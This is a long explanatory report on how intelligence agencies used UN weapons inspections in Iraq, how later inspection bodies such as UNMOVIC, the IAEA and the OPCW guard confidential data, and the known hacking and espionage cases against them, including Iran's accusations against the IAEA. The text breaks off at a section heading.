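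The strikes hit 87 of the 100 targets on the list. Of the 100, Arkin counted 49 that belonged to the regime itself, such as palaces, secret police offices, and guard and transport units. Another 35 were air defences, 13 were connected with banned weapons or missiles, and three were Republican Guard bases in the south. In the 1991 war the Americans had hit only two installations that protected Saddam, but in 1998 such places made up a fifth of the list. At Radwaniyah, a palace complex outside Baghdad, planners picked out the barracks of individual Special Republican Guard battalions. They also targeted the computer centre of the Special Security Organization.

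UNSCOM's files were also useful against the missile industry. Its cameras monitored every suspected missile plant on the list, according to Arkin, and it had catalogued machines that Iraq could not replace. General Anthony Zinni, the American commander in the region, would bomb only sites that his staff had identified with high certainty, which inspectors who have walked through a building can provide. His rule also helps explain why so few targets involved chemical or biological weapons, since planners could not locate any production sites precisely enough.

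The US government described its purpose differently. Air University (2005), part of the US Air Force, quotes Defense Secretary William Cohen's aims: to degrade Iraq's ability to make and use weapons of mass destruction, to reduce the threat to its neighbours, and to show the consequences of defying its obligations. The planners listed the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard under "WMD security" because these units hid the weapons. But the same units also kept Saddam in power, and a senior official described the message to him as "We've penetrated your security, we're inside your brain".

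Arkin's article names the inspection folders as the source and does not mention the intercepts. The United States had not needed to spy to obtain much of what such folders contained, because its officials had helped to plan inspections and had studied the U-2 film, and most of this sharing was authorised.

There is less evidence that the intercepts helped to choose targets. Lynch (1999), in the Boston Globe's 6 January report *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, called it unclear whether they had, but pointed out that the strikes hit organisations UNSCOM was investigating and the home of Abid Hamid Mahmoud, who ran both the concealment of weapons and Saddam's personal security. American officials admitted soon afterwards that the intercepts had included details of possible targets. Vest and Madsen went further, arguing that the Americans took over the eavesdropping mainly to collect information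 for future bombing.

Arkin himself may later have drawn the same link. An anonymous comment on emptywheel's blog post *They've Been Lying since 1991* (2005) quotes him as writing that the eavesdropping had mapped Saddam's inner circle and guards, and that the intelligence was so good "for targeting purposes" that the Clinton administration could not resist attacking. In the quoted passage, Arkin also writes that Kofi Annan's office had hired him in 1998 to look into the spying allegations. A quotation in a blog comment is weak evidence, and Arkin does not say how he knew what the planners had relied on.

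The United States also had satellites, defectors and its own interception of Iraqi signals. Hussein Kamel had named the units that hid the weapons, and Radwaniyah was already a target in 1991. The planners very likely used material from inspections, since Arkin's sources said they did and the target list is consistent with this. The intercepts probably helped too, but nobody outside the American government can say which targets, if any, depended on them.

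### What the absence of inspectors cost

In January 1999 France and Russia were already proposing to lift the oil embargo in return for a new monitoring system, and Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM. Weiner (1999) points out in the New York Times article *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* that both countries were eager to do business with Baghdad, which owed them billions of dollars. They would probably have opposed UNSCOM's return in any case, but the spying revelations gave them a much better argument.

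UNSCOM's secrecy had already caused tension with Russia, China and France, Weiner reported, because only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the eavesdropping system of March 1998. Gordon Oehler, a former director of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told Weiner that letting those three countries in "would kill it". Oehler was probably right that a secret shared with every Council member would not have stayed secret. But UNSCOM got its authority from the whole Council, and it could not easily keep it while hiding its methods from three of the five permanent members.

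Gellman's report of 2 March did further damage because the Council was then designing a new monitoring system, and most of the espionage he described had used the old one as cover. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried that the charges would make future arms control agreements harder to verify, according to Springer. Butler had already said he would not seek another term when his ended in June.

No UN inspector searched for chemical, biological or missile work in Iraq for almost four years. UNMOVIC wrote in its review that Iraq did banned missile work "only" between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were absent. But the same paragraph mentions missile projects that Iraq tried to conceal in 1992 and 1993, and that stopped once the monitoring system was working. It is more accurate to say that UNMOVIC knew of no banned missile work while monitoring was in full operation. UNMOVIC had inherited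 the system and wanted to defend it, but its view that monitoring prevented such work is plausible. Iraq was still allowed to make short-range missiles, so it had legal factories and engineers, and only someone inside the factories could see whether they were keeping to the range limit.

In June 2000, a few months after he became UNMOVIC's chairman, Blix told Arms Control Today, in *Anticipating Inspections*, that Iraq had reportedly rebuilt missile factories hit in December 1998, and that satellites couldn't show what went on under the new roofs. He was much less worried about nuclear weapons, because an enrichment industry is too big to hide from satellites and would take more than eighteen months to build.

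The spying explains only part of this gap. Blix said in 2000 that Iraq would not accept any inspections until the bombing, the no-fly zones and the sanctions ended. Iraq invited the inspectors back in September 2002, and Blix later said the main reason was the American military build-up. Without the spying, Iraq would still have had strong reasons to keep inspectors out. But the Council might have agreed sooner on what to demand, and Blix thought it had much more influence when its members were united.

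### The Amorim panel

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to chair a panel on how to restart inspections. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, including Duelfer, who by Gellman's account had known about the hidden antennas. The panel met from 23 to 27 February and from 22 to 27 March, and the relay story broke between the two sessions.

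The panel's report, published in Amorim (1999), *Letter Dated 27 March 1999*, never mentions espionage. It praises UNSCOM and the IAEA for eliminating the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes, warns that the Council was losing knowledge of Iraq's factories with every month the inspectors were absent, and proposes monitoring that would be, "if anything, more intrusive" than before. But much of its chapter on organisation reads like a response to press reports of the spying.

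- Staff: the UN should employ inspectors directly wherever it could and limit its use of people whom governments lent free of charge. All of them would count as international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government.
- Equipment: the inspectors should choose and buy their own monitoring technology. They should set specifications for every device they installed, down to the power units, and decide who was qualified to maintain it.
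- Analysis: the inspection body should be able to analyse samples itself and draw its own conclusions from aerial and satellite pictures.
- Money: it needed a long-term, adequate and independent source of funds.
- Intelligence: the relationship with governments that provided it "should be one-way only", though inspectors might talk to them to clarify a tip.

The panel added that nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Council's resolutions. It also suggested that a reformed commission could hear Iraq's complaints about inspectors' behavior.

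Some of these proposals addressed weaknesses that had already become less serious. Until 1996 UNSCOM was funded by donations and frozen Iraqi assets. After that it received 0.8 per cent of the money from Iraq's supervised oil sales. The Americans nevertheless took over the scanner operation in March 1998, when UNSCOM's funding was at its most secure. Even with that money, UNSCOM could not decode and translate the recordings by itself.

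The proposals on staff also repeated UNSCOM's own rules against taking instructions from governments. The panel added that the agreements inspectors signed should be enforceable, which it said would require the full cooperation of member states. That cooperation is hard to expect when the state that must punish the inspector also received the information.

The proposal on equipment might have made more difference. An inspection body that bought its relays on the open market and serviced them with its own engineers would have closed the route Gellman described, or at least forced an intelligence service to tamper with the equipment before delivery.

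### Resolution 1284 and UNMOVIC

The Council took nearly nine months to act. It adopted Resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999, with Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstaining. The resolution created UNMOVIC, with a College of Commissioners to advise its chairman. The Council also offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated for 120 days and made progress on the main unresolved questions. UNMOVIC kept all of UNSCOM's rights of access.

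Blix became chairman of UNMOVIC in March 2000. Some governments wanted him to start with an entirely new staff, but he refused because he thought he needed people who knew Iraq's programmes. About a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff stayed on. He did not investigate how UNSCOM had handled intelligence and told Arms Control Today that he saw no need to. He only had the impression that intelligence had come in through many channels and that different groups had dealt with it. He based UNMOVIC's rules on his practice at the IAEA.

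| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff contracts | Governments lent and paid nearly everyone | UN employees on fixed-term or short-term contracts, with a few borrowed specialists |
| Equipment | Mostly from member states | Mostly bought by UNMOVIC, with some loans |
| Laboratories | Outside teams took and analysed samples | Its own screening laboratory and a network of reference laboratories |
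| Entry point for intelligence | Several, by Blix's impression | One office, and the chairman |
| Direction of flow | Both ways, with the chairman's approval | From governments to inspectors only |

UNMOVIC also changed how inspections were organised. Only members of its headquarters staff could lead a team, whereas UNSCOM had often taken the leaders of its monitoring teams from outside. All UNMOVIC inspectors trained for several weeks, while UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days of training in Bahrain and the others none. UNMOVIC stopped using Gateway and sent its inspectors through Cyprus instead of Bahrain.

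The changes had drawbacks. In UNSCOM's early years, governments lent it their best experts for free, and its first team reached Iraq within weeks. UNMOVIC had more than two years to prepare, because Iraq would not let it in. Few people have ever produced biological or chemical weapons in bulk, and they live in a small number of countries, so an inspection body that recruits from many countries will have trouble finding them. UNMOVIC admits that neither commission covered every kind of expertise.

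UNMOVIC did not become fully independent either. It bought commercial satellite images, which by 2003 could show objects 60 centimetres across. American U-2s and French Mirages also flew for it free of charge, which left both governments well placed to see the pictures. Governments still lent it medical and communications staff and some special equipment, such as ground-penetrating radar. These loans were small compared with UNSCOM's, but communications and aerial photography are two areas where an intelligence service would most like to help.

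### The dispute over the one-way rule

Under Blix's rule, a single expert would receive all intelligence from governments and judge whether it was credible, and only the expert and Blix would automatically see it. If UNMOVIC wanted to use a tip in an inspection, the government that had supplied it would decide whether doing so would put its source at risk. UNMOVIC would give nothing in exchange. "We are not in the intelligence-trading business," Blix said. He promised to dismiss any inspector who turned out to be working for another agency.

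The rule was meant to reassure both Iraq and the governments that supplied intelligence. Iraq needed to know that inspectors were not gathering intelligence for Washington, and Blix said their job was to look for banned weapons, not for Saddam or his anti-aircraft guns. The governments needed to know that their intelligence would not spread through the UN. Having a single entry point for intelligence helped reassure both, but giving nothing back to the governments reassured only Iraq.

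UNMOVIC's review acknowledges that providers of information would expect feedback, and says that nobody can know how much governments held back because they got no feedback or because they feared a leak. Private companies also withheld information that might have been useful, so a lack of feedback cannot have been the only issue.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group headed by David Albright, a former nuclear inspector in Iraq, called it shortsighted to cut off all information to governments. It proposed that inspectors who followed up a government's tip should report their findings to that government under a controlled procedure. The government could then correct its analysis and send better tips. It would also learn which sources to distrust, because an informant whose claims repeatedly prove false is probably wrong about other things. Governments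 could also use the findings to prosecute companies that had broken export laws. The institute said such exchanges had been critical to many of the best inspections of the 1990s.

It distinguished such exchange from spying, which in its view begins when a government uses inspections for missions of its own, outside the inspectors' mandate. It also supported Blix's efforts to make his staff independent. Blix accepted that inspectors had to tell governments what they were interested in, or they would get nothing relevant. Even a question reveals information, since a supplier country asked about a machine's serial number learns that the machine is in Iraq. The two sides therefore agreed about most things, but they still disputed whether a government should hear privately how its tip had turned out.

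UNSCOM's history is the best argument against the institute's proposal. Ekeus had a controlled procedure for his exchanges with Israel, Britain and the United States, and it worked until the United States, the strongest partner, changed the terms in 1998. Any such procedure would need a way to refuse a partner the inspectors can't do without, and the institute does not describe one. Private feedback would also favour the few countries with large intelligence services, which had annoyed Russia, China and France.

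Blix does not seem to have answered the institute directly, but his practice was less strict than his rule. He said years later that UNMOVIC had probably told governments whether it had found anything at the sites they named. He thought a rigid inspector would have told them to wait for the report to the Security Council, and that it was reasonable to be a little more flexible. So governments got at least some of the feedback the institute wanted, by word of mouth and without any written procedure to limit it.

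The rule had one real test, from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, when UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. Little intelligence came in at first. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, from June 2003, Blix recalled asking the American secretary of state and national security adviser for more. The supply improved after the Council adopted Resolution 1441 in November 2002, which gave Iraq a final chance to comply, and after President Bush had met Blix. By about January 2003 Blix no longer complained about the number of sites. The rule had not changed, which suggests that the flow of intelligence depended more on whether Washington wanted to help the inspectors than on what it got in return.

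The intelligence agencies' tips were poor. Inspectors went to many sites the agencies had named and found something at only three, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. One tip led to a stash of documents, perhaps papers a scientist had taken home. Blix thought American teams had probably visited the remaining sites after the invasion and found them no more helpful. If so, the one-way rule did not cause UNMOVIC to miss any important discovery.

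This result also gives some support to the institute. Only three finds from so many tips was strong evidence of problems with the sources, including the defectors on whom several governments relied. Under the institute's procedure, each government would have received that evidence case by case, early enough to re-examine its informants. But the governments already had warnings from Blix's informal answers and his reports to the Council, and the United States invaded anyway. A formal exchange might have improved the analysts' work without changing the decision to invade.

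It is harder to say whether the rule won Iraq's trust. Iraqi officials still sometimes accused UNMOVIC's inspectors of spying and asked why they needed to know certain things. But Iraq never denied them access, although it had often denied access to UNSCOM. Blix, who had told his inspectors not to humiliate or provoke their hosts, gave their conduct some of the credit. The invasion force gathering on Iraq's borders may have mattered more.

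The rule did not make the inspectors' findings secret, and it could not stop governments from bugging UN officials. Blix pointed out that the IAEA's agreements with the states it inspects oblige it to keep their information confidential. UNMOVIC had no such agreement with Iraq, and it reported to the members of the Security Council, including the United States.

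## How do the IAEA and the OPCW protect inspection data, and who has broken in?

Unlike UNMOVIC, the IAEA and the OPCW have agreed with the countries they inspect on what they may learn and whom they may tell. The rules restrict inspectors and other staff most. They restrict member governments less, and those governments lawfully receive much of the data. The rules also cannot stop outsiders from trying to hack or bug the organisations.

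### What the treaties promise

The IAEA signs a separate agreement with each state it inspects. Since the early 1970s, its agreements with members of the non-proliferation treaty that don't have nuclear weapons have followed a model text known as INFCIRC/153. The agency promises to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to pass nothing it learns to any state, organisation or person. But it may give "specific information" to its Board of Governors, and to staff who need it for their work, as far as its inspection duties require. Details of one country's nuclear industry can therefore lawfully reach the 35 governments on the board, and the clause does not require them to keep the details secret.

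In 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA adopted a second model text, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. By the end of 2025 it was in force in 144 states, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), which reprints the text. These states must describe every building on a nuclear site and supply a map. They must also declare nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the capacity of their uranium mines, and their plans for the next ten years. In exchange, the agency must maintain a "stringent regime" to protect confidential information, and the Board approves and periodically reviews that regime.

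Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention share far more with one another. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, every member routinely receives the others' initial and annual declarations. Each government must protect what it receives according to its classification and, if asked, explain how it does so.

The annex is much stricter with inspectors. They may ask only for information their mandate requires, and may not record anything they happen to notice that is unrelated to chemical weapons. UNMOVIC's habit of collecting everything just in case would have broken this rule. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the staff must, if necessary, make them less sensitive before anyone outside the organisation and the inspected state sees them.

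### Keeping secrets out of the files

Under INFCIRC/153 a state may ask inspectors to study sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as they can return to look at it again. The OPCW's annex similarly allows photographs and plans needed for only one plant to stay locked up there. Keeping papers in the host country protects them from hackers who break into the inspection body's headquarters, and limits a leak to what an insider remembers or has written down. It does little against undercover collection, because an inspector who works for an intelligence service can still read the drawings. It also gives the host control of the evidence. From February 2021 Iran kept the recordings from some of the IAEA's cameras and did not let the agency see them.

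Companies in the United States can also ask the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, not to send a sensitive document to the IAEA. The company must identify the document and explain its reasons in full. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and considers the IAEA's own duty to keep information secret.

Managed access lets inspectors into a site while the host shields secrets unrelated to the inspection. A state with an Additional Protocol may request it to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security rules, or to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons. The arrangements must not keep inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. For inspections that one member demands of another, the Chemical Weapons Convention lists methods the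 host may use, such as removing papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers, or letting inspectors pick at random which rooms to enter.

Information that a host hides through managed access is safe from all four routes, because the inspectors never see it. But managed access does not protect anything the inspectors need to see, and a cheating government can use it to hide violations. The United States, which accepts IAEA inspections voluntarily as a recognised nuclear weapon state, can go further and exclude inspectors altogether from activities of direct national security significance, without having to justify it. According to the US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the United States also negotiated a side arrangement to protect national security information when inspectors do come.

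Inspectors sometimes need evidence that is itself secret. For example, a radiation detector can confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead, but the full readings would also reveal something about the weapon's design. An information barrier solves this by putting the detector's computer in a closed, shielded box. The computer compares the readings with limits both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum mass of plutonium and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which is typical of weapons-grade material. It then lights a green or red lamp and keeps none of the readings. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002 but never put them into regular use.

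An information barrier works only if both sides trust the box. The host worries that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. The antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's relay stations show that the host's worry is reasonable. If the box does only what both sides agreed, it blocks all four routes, because nobody ever holds the measurement, but a secretly altered box would be well suited to collection under cover. OPCW inspectors can do something similar in chemical analysis by running their instruments in a restricted mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so that a company's other products stay secret.

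### Guarding what inspectors take away

Inspection bodies still have to take a great deal of information back to headquarters. The IAEA alone registered 23,682 official communications from member states in 2020, about 65 a day, and has built an encrypted website with two-step login to receive them.

OPCW (1997), the organisation's confidentiality policy, classifies information as restricted, protected or highly protected. According to later guidance, OPCW (2008), the level depends mainly on how much damage disclosure could do to a state, a company or the organisation itself, and how much advantage it could give to anyone in particular. Each job description specifies which confidential information the holder may see, and staff may see only what they need for their work. These rules limit how much a single dishonest employee can leak and how much an intruder can steal through one employee's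 account. They do not stop leaks by senior staff or database administrators who need to see nearly everything, and they do not stop governments from using the contents of documents they are entitled to read.

The IAEA and the OPCW disguise the origin of samples before other laboratories analyse them. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where staff remove identifying details, give each sample a code and distribute the samples among laboratories in several countries. The OPCW sends samples to at least two outside laboratories and adds control samples of known composition to test their work. A technician who wanted to leak results would not know which country they concerned, and a laboratory that falsified a result would probably be caught when the others' results differed.

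Coding samples gives less protection against the governments that own the laboratories, some of which have nuclear weapons and long experience of analysing other countries' material. They might recognise a plant from the isotopes in a sample, or guess from the news which inspection it came from. A government that obtained the results could also quote them selectively. On 14 April 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced what he said were confidential findings from the Swiss laboratory at Spiez, which had analysed samples for the OPCW after the nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Lavrov said the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, and that Russia had never made it. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had prepared a control sample containing a chemical used to make BZ, and that this chemical had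 nothing to do with Salisbury. Lavrov apparently had real information from the testing, but how Russia got it is not publicly known.

The IAEA also encrypts pictures from its cameras and adds a digital signature so that its staff can detect altered images. Under the Additional Protocol, states must allow such equipment to transmit data unattended, and the agency may use satellite links after consulting the host. Encryption protects the pictures on the way to Vienna, but not from anyone who can read them after they arrive, and it can't stop someone from hiding extra equipment, such as an antenna, in the camera housing.

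### Choosing and binding the inspectors

Staff of the IAEA and the OPCW must not take orders from governments. The IAEA's Statute forbids them to seek or receive outside instructions or to disclose confidential information, and every member state agrees not to try to influence them. All staff must swear or affirm this. In the IAEA's 1959 text, the employee promises to act "with the interests of the Agency only in view". The Chemical Weapons Convention contains nearly the same ban. OPCW staff also sign individual secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but the ban on disclosure has no time limit.

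These promises are meant to prevent leaks and collection under cover, but they restrain only inspectors who intend to keep them. UNSCOM's inspectors had made similar promises and, by Ritter's account, briefed their governments anyway. Inspectors employed by the IAEA or the OPCW depend less on their governments than seconded staff do. But both organisations normally limit professional staff to about seven years' service, so many inspectors have to think about their next job at home. Governments also still lend experts to the IAEA at their own expense, and its Statute allows members to provide equipment and services.

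Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA needs the inspected state's consent to each inspector, and the state can withdraw that consent at any time. If repeated refusals hamper inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The Additional Protocol makes appointments easier, because an inspector counts as accepted if the state does not object within three months. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state.

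The veto helps against leaks and collection under cover only if the host already knows or suspects whom an inspector works for. A state can also use it to exclude the inspectors most likely to catch it cheating. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced enrichment experts. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed it.

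States with an Additional Protocol have two further protections that Iraq lacked. Their officials may accompany inspectors, as long as this does not delay the work. The protocol also lists what inspectors may do at each kind of site, such as look around, take samples or measure radiation, and any new technique needs the Board's approval and consultations with the state. An inspector carrying a radio scanner in a backpack would be breaking the IAEA's rules, and the state's escort would have a fair chance of noticing.

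### Who has broken in

None of these rules binds an intelligence service that attacks an inspection body from outside. In December 2004 the Washington Post, citing three unnamed American officials, reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then IAEA Director General, and Iranian diplomats. The officials said colleagues were searching the transcripts for material that could force him out. People who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had always assumed that such things went on. The administration did not confirm the report, but it opposed a third term for ElBaradei at the time, which makes the report somewhat more credible. The calls may have shown how he was negotiating with Iran, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone took inspection files.

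Clare Short, who had resigned from the British cabinet over Iraq, told the BBC on 26 February 2004 that British intelligence had spied on Kofi Annan's office before the war and that she had read transcripts of his conversations. Tony Blair, the prime minister, called her remarks deeply irresponsible and refused to say whether they were true. Her claim deserves some weight because she had been in a position to see such transcripts, but she offered no documents.

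Blix then told the Guardian that he suspected the United States had bugged his office and his home, but he had no proof. His best evidence was a visit from an American official, John Wolf, shortly before the invasion. Wolf showed him photographs of Iraqi weapons that Blix thought could only have come from UNMOVIC, and would not say how he had got them. Blix thought a member of his staff might have handed them over or someone might have broken into a secure fax, but he could not tell which.

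In May 2011 anonymous diplomats told the Associated Press that the IAEA was looking into whether Iranian officials had tampered with telephones and laptops that inspectors had left unattended during visits to Iran. An inspected state would obviously want to know what the inspectors suspect and where they will go next, but the diplomats described only a suspicion of tampering.

The 2012 theft of IAEA data is better documented, but it was less serious than it first sounded. On 25 November, a group calling itself Parastoo, Persian for "swallow", published contact details of more than 100 scientists who had worked with the agency. It demanded an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. In DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012), an IAEA spokesperson confirmed that the information came from an old server the agency had shut down some time before. The theft happened several months before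 Parastoo published the details, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information*.

AFP's *IAEA head 'confident' no sensitive information hacked* (2012) reported that Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, said he was confident that the hackers had taken no inspection data, but admitted that the agency was still analysing the incident and did not know everything that had happened. The published list supports him. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis looked up people on it for Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) and concluded that they helped the agency compile physics data for fusion research and had nothing to do with inspections. When the group later claimed to hold confidential material, The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information* quoted Lewis's doubts.

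The group's name and demands suggested a link to Iran, but they do not show that the Iranian government was involved. The harm fell mainly on the scientists, because Parastoo threatened to publish their whereabouts and personal details unless they signed a petition against Israel. The hackers may have picked them by mistake, but a more capable group that obtained a list of actual inspectors, or of scientists whom inspectors had interviewed, could threaten those people in the same way.

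The strongest evidence of a government attack on an inspection body concerns the OPCW in The Hague. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports on 10 April 2018. Three days later, Dutch military intelligence caught them trying to hack into the OPCW's network from a hired car next to its headquarters. The Dutch expelled them the same day and kept the equipment they left behind. Officials said the intruders had not breached the OPCW's systems, so they apparently took nothing.

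The OPCW was then working on the Skripal case, according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one of their laptops showed searches about the Spiez laboratory. They may have wanted to learn the findings early or find material to discredit them. Russia mocked the accusation, according to DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018). But the Dutch published photographs, passport details, a car rental contract and a taxi receipt from a street behind a GRU barracks in Moscow. This is far more evidence than any government has published about American or British eavesdropping on UN officials.

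The Dutch identified the team partly from a tip by another country's intelligence service. The OPCW, like other inspection bodies, depends on its host government to protect it from spies, and that government has its own allies and opponents. The Netherlands had far more reason to expose a Russian operation than it would have had to expose one by a close partner, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to which countries spy on inspectors most.

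None of these public accounts shows an outsider stealing a large amount of inspection data, but a successful theft is less likely to become public than a failed one. The IAEA told its Board in May 2025 that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents.

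## What does Iran say the IAEA passed to its enemies, and what evidence has it given?

Iranian officials have said for more than a decade that the IAEA helps Iran's enemies. They have accused it of exposing scientists who were later assassinated, leaking a confidential agreement, letting saboteurs use its cameras, and passing secrets to Israel. They have offered little evidence. The IAEA accuses Iran of obtaining the agency's own confidential documents, and that accusation is better supported.

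Iran has a lot to lose from a leak, because inspectors have spent more time there than in any comparable country. In 2024 the IAEA carried out 682 inspections in the 32 states that had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, and 493 of them took place in Iran. These figures come from Iran's own diplomatic note of June 2025, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran cited them to prove that it cooperated, but they also give an idea of how much the agency's files must contain about Iranian plants.

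### The murdered scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins in Tehran killed four scientists and engineers whom press reports linked to the nuclear programme. A fifth scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb and soon afterwards became head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who Western governments said had led a nuclear weapons project in the early 2000s, was shot dead in November 2020. Most outside observers blamed Israel for these attacks, but it did not claim responsibility at the time. In June 2025 Israel killed more scientists, including Abbasi, and announced that it had done so.

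Iran brought its suspicions to the UN Security Council in January 2012, just after a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant. Eshagh Al Habib, Iran's deputy ambassador, said there was a strong suspicion that the killers had used information from UN bodies, including the Council's own sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists. His evidence was that Ahmadi Roshan had met IAEA inspectors shortly before he died. This proves little, because inspectors visited Natanz often and would have met many of its managers. The Israeli military's spokesman wrote that he would not shed a tear over the killing but did not know who had done it. Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, denied that the United States had any part in it.

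Iran's enemies could have identified Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh without a leak, because in March 2007 the Security Council published both names in a list of people whose assets governments had to freeze. The entry for Fakhrizadeh recorded that Iran had refused an IAEA request to interview him, so inspectors cannot have learned much from him in person. The four men who died between 2010 and 2012 were not on the list. In their cases Iran's suspicion depends on the interviews alone, and the IAEA's rules forbid its staff to reveal what they learn in interviews.

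Abbasi went further in September 2012, when he told the IAEA's General Conference that terrorists and saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He pointed out that explosives had cut the power lines to the enrichment plant at Fordow on 17 August, and that early the next morning inspectors had asked to make an unannounced visit. He asked who else could have got into the plant so quickly to record the damage. An inspector could have told the attackers whether the plant had lost power. But unannounced visits were a normal part of the agency's work at enrichment plants, and Abbasi did not show that anyone had reported to the attackers.

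The charge resurfaced after the June 2025 war. Amir Ebrahim Rasouli, an aide to the speaker of Iran's parliament, told the Lebanese channel Al Mayadeen that IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi had given Israel confidential information, including scientists' names. He also accused inspectors of spying at nuclear sites and "playing a role" in the assassinations, according to the translation in *Aide To Iranian Parliament Chief*, an article by the Iranian outlet Iran Front Page. The article includes no document and no inspector's name.

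Israel clearly had other sources. *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*, a Reuters article republished by The Jerusalem Post, points to Fakhrizadeh's killing and to the Israeli operatives who helped find targets inside Iran during the war. In November 2026 Iran's parliament began to reorganise the intelligence ministry because of such failures. An inspector might know a scientist's name and field, but the killers also needed his address and his route to the office, which the IAEA has no reason to ask for.

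### The Parchin arrangement

In July 2015 Iran and six powers made a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. At the same time, Iran and the IAEA settled how the agency would close its investigation of past weapons work. One open question concerned Parchin, a military site near Tehran where the agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a steel chamber. Iran and the IAEA agreed on a confidential procedure for inspecting the site.

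On 19 August the Associated Press reported what it said was a draft of this arrangement, and published the text soon afterwards. Under the draft, Iranian staff would take the photographs, video and samples in the suspect building and hand them to the agency. Critics in the US Congress, which was then deciding whether to reject the nuclear deal, said Iran would be inspecting itself.

Around the same time, Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iran had written to Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, warning that it would lose trust in the agency if the arrangement's secrets came out. Amano said he was legally obliged not to publish the document, and that claims he had handed inspections over to Iran misrepresented the agency's work.

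In this case the breach is certain, because newspapers published the text. In September Kamalvandi confirmed the text's main point, that Iranian experts had taken the samples with no inspectors present. Amano, who had gone into the building himself, said that the agency had supervised the process to its own standards.

The Associated Press relied on unnamed officials, and the IAEA had briefed the six powers on the arrangement, so the draft could have come from a foreign ministry as easily as from the agency's staff. An Iranian opponent of the deal could also have supplied it. If a government passed on what the agency had lawfully told it, the agency's own security did not fail, although Iran would have had the same grievance. The damage was political in any case, because a list of sampling points in one building would have been of little use to a foreign intelligence service, and the leak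 went to a news agency.

### The cameras at Karaj

On 23 June 2021 a drone attacked a workshop in Karaj, west of Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran blamed Israel. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras at the workshop and badly damaged another, and Iran then took all four down.

Iran refused for months to let the agency install new cameras. Officials said security and judicial investigators were still examining whether the attackers had used the old ones, but did not explain how the attackers could have done so. In principle, someone who had broken into a camera might have learned the workshop's layout or the hours when it was empty. Iran published no findings showing that this had happened.

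Grossi called the idea absurd. In December 2021 he showed journalists a camera of the same model and explained that such cameras stored their pictures in a sealed housing and transmitted nothing. The agency also offered to let Iranian experts examine a sample camera with its inspectors present, and Iran then agreed to let the agency install replacements. The agency still wanted the memory unit of the destroyed camera, which would have contained its last recordings, but Iran did not produce it.

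Other evidence makes the charge unlikely. Iran had been withholding the recordings since February 2021, so there were no recent pictures in Vienna to steal. Anyone who wanted them would have had to get at the cameras in the workshop itself. The New York Times reported at the time that the workshop had been on a list of targets that Israel showed the Trump administration early in 2020, more than a year before the attack. An inspector who serviced the cameras could still have described the building to somebody, but that would be a different charge from the one Iran made, and it would apply to every site that inspectors visit.

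### Agency documents in Iranian hands

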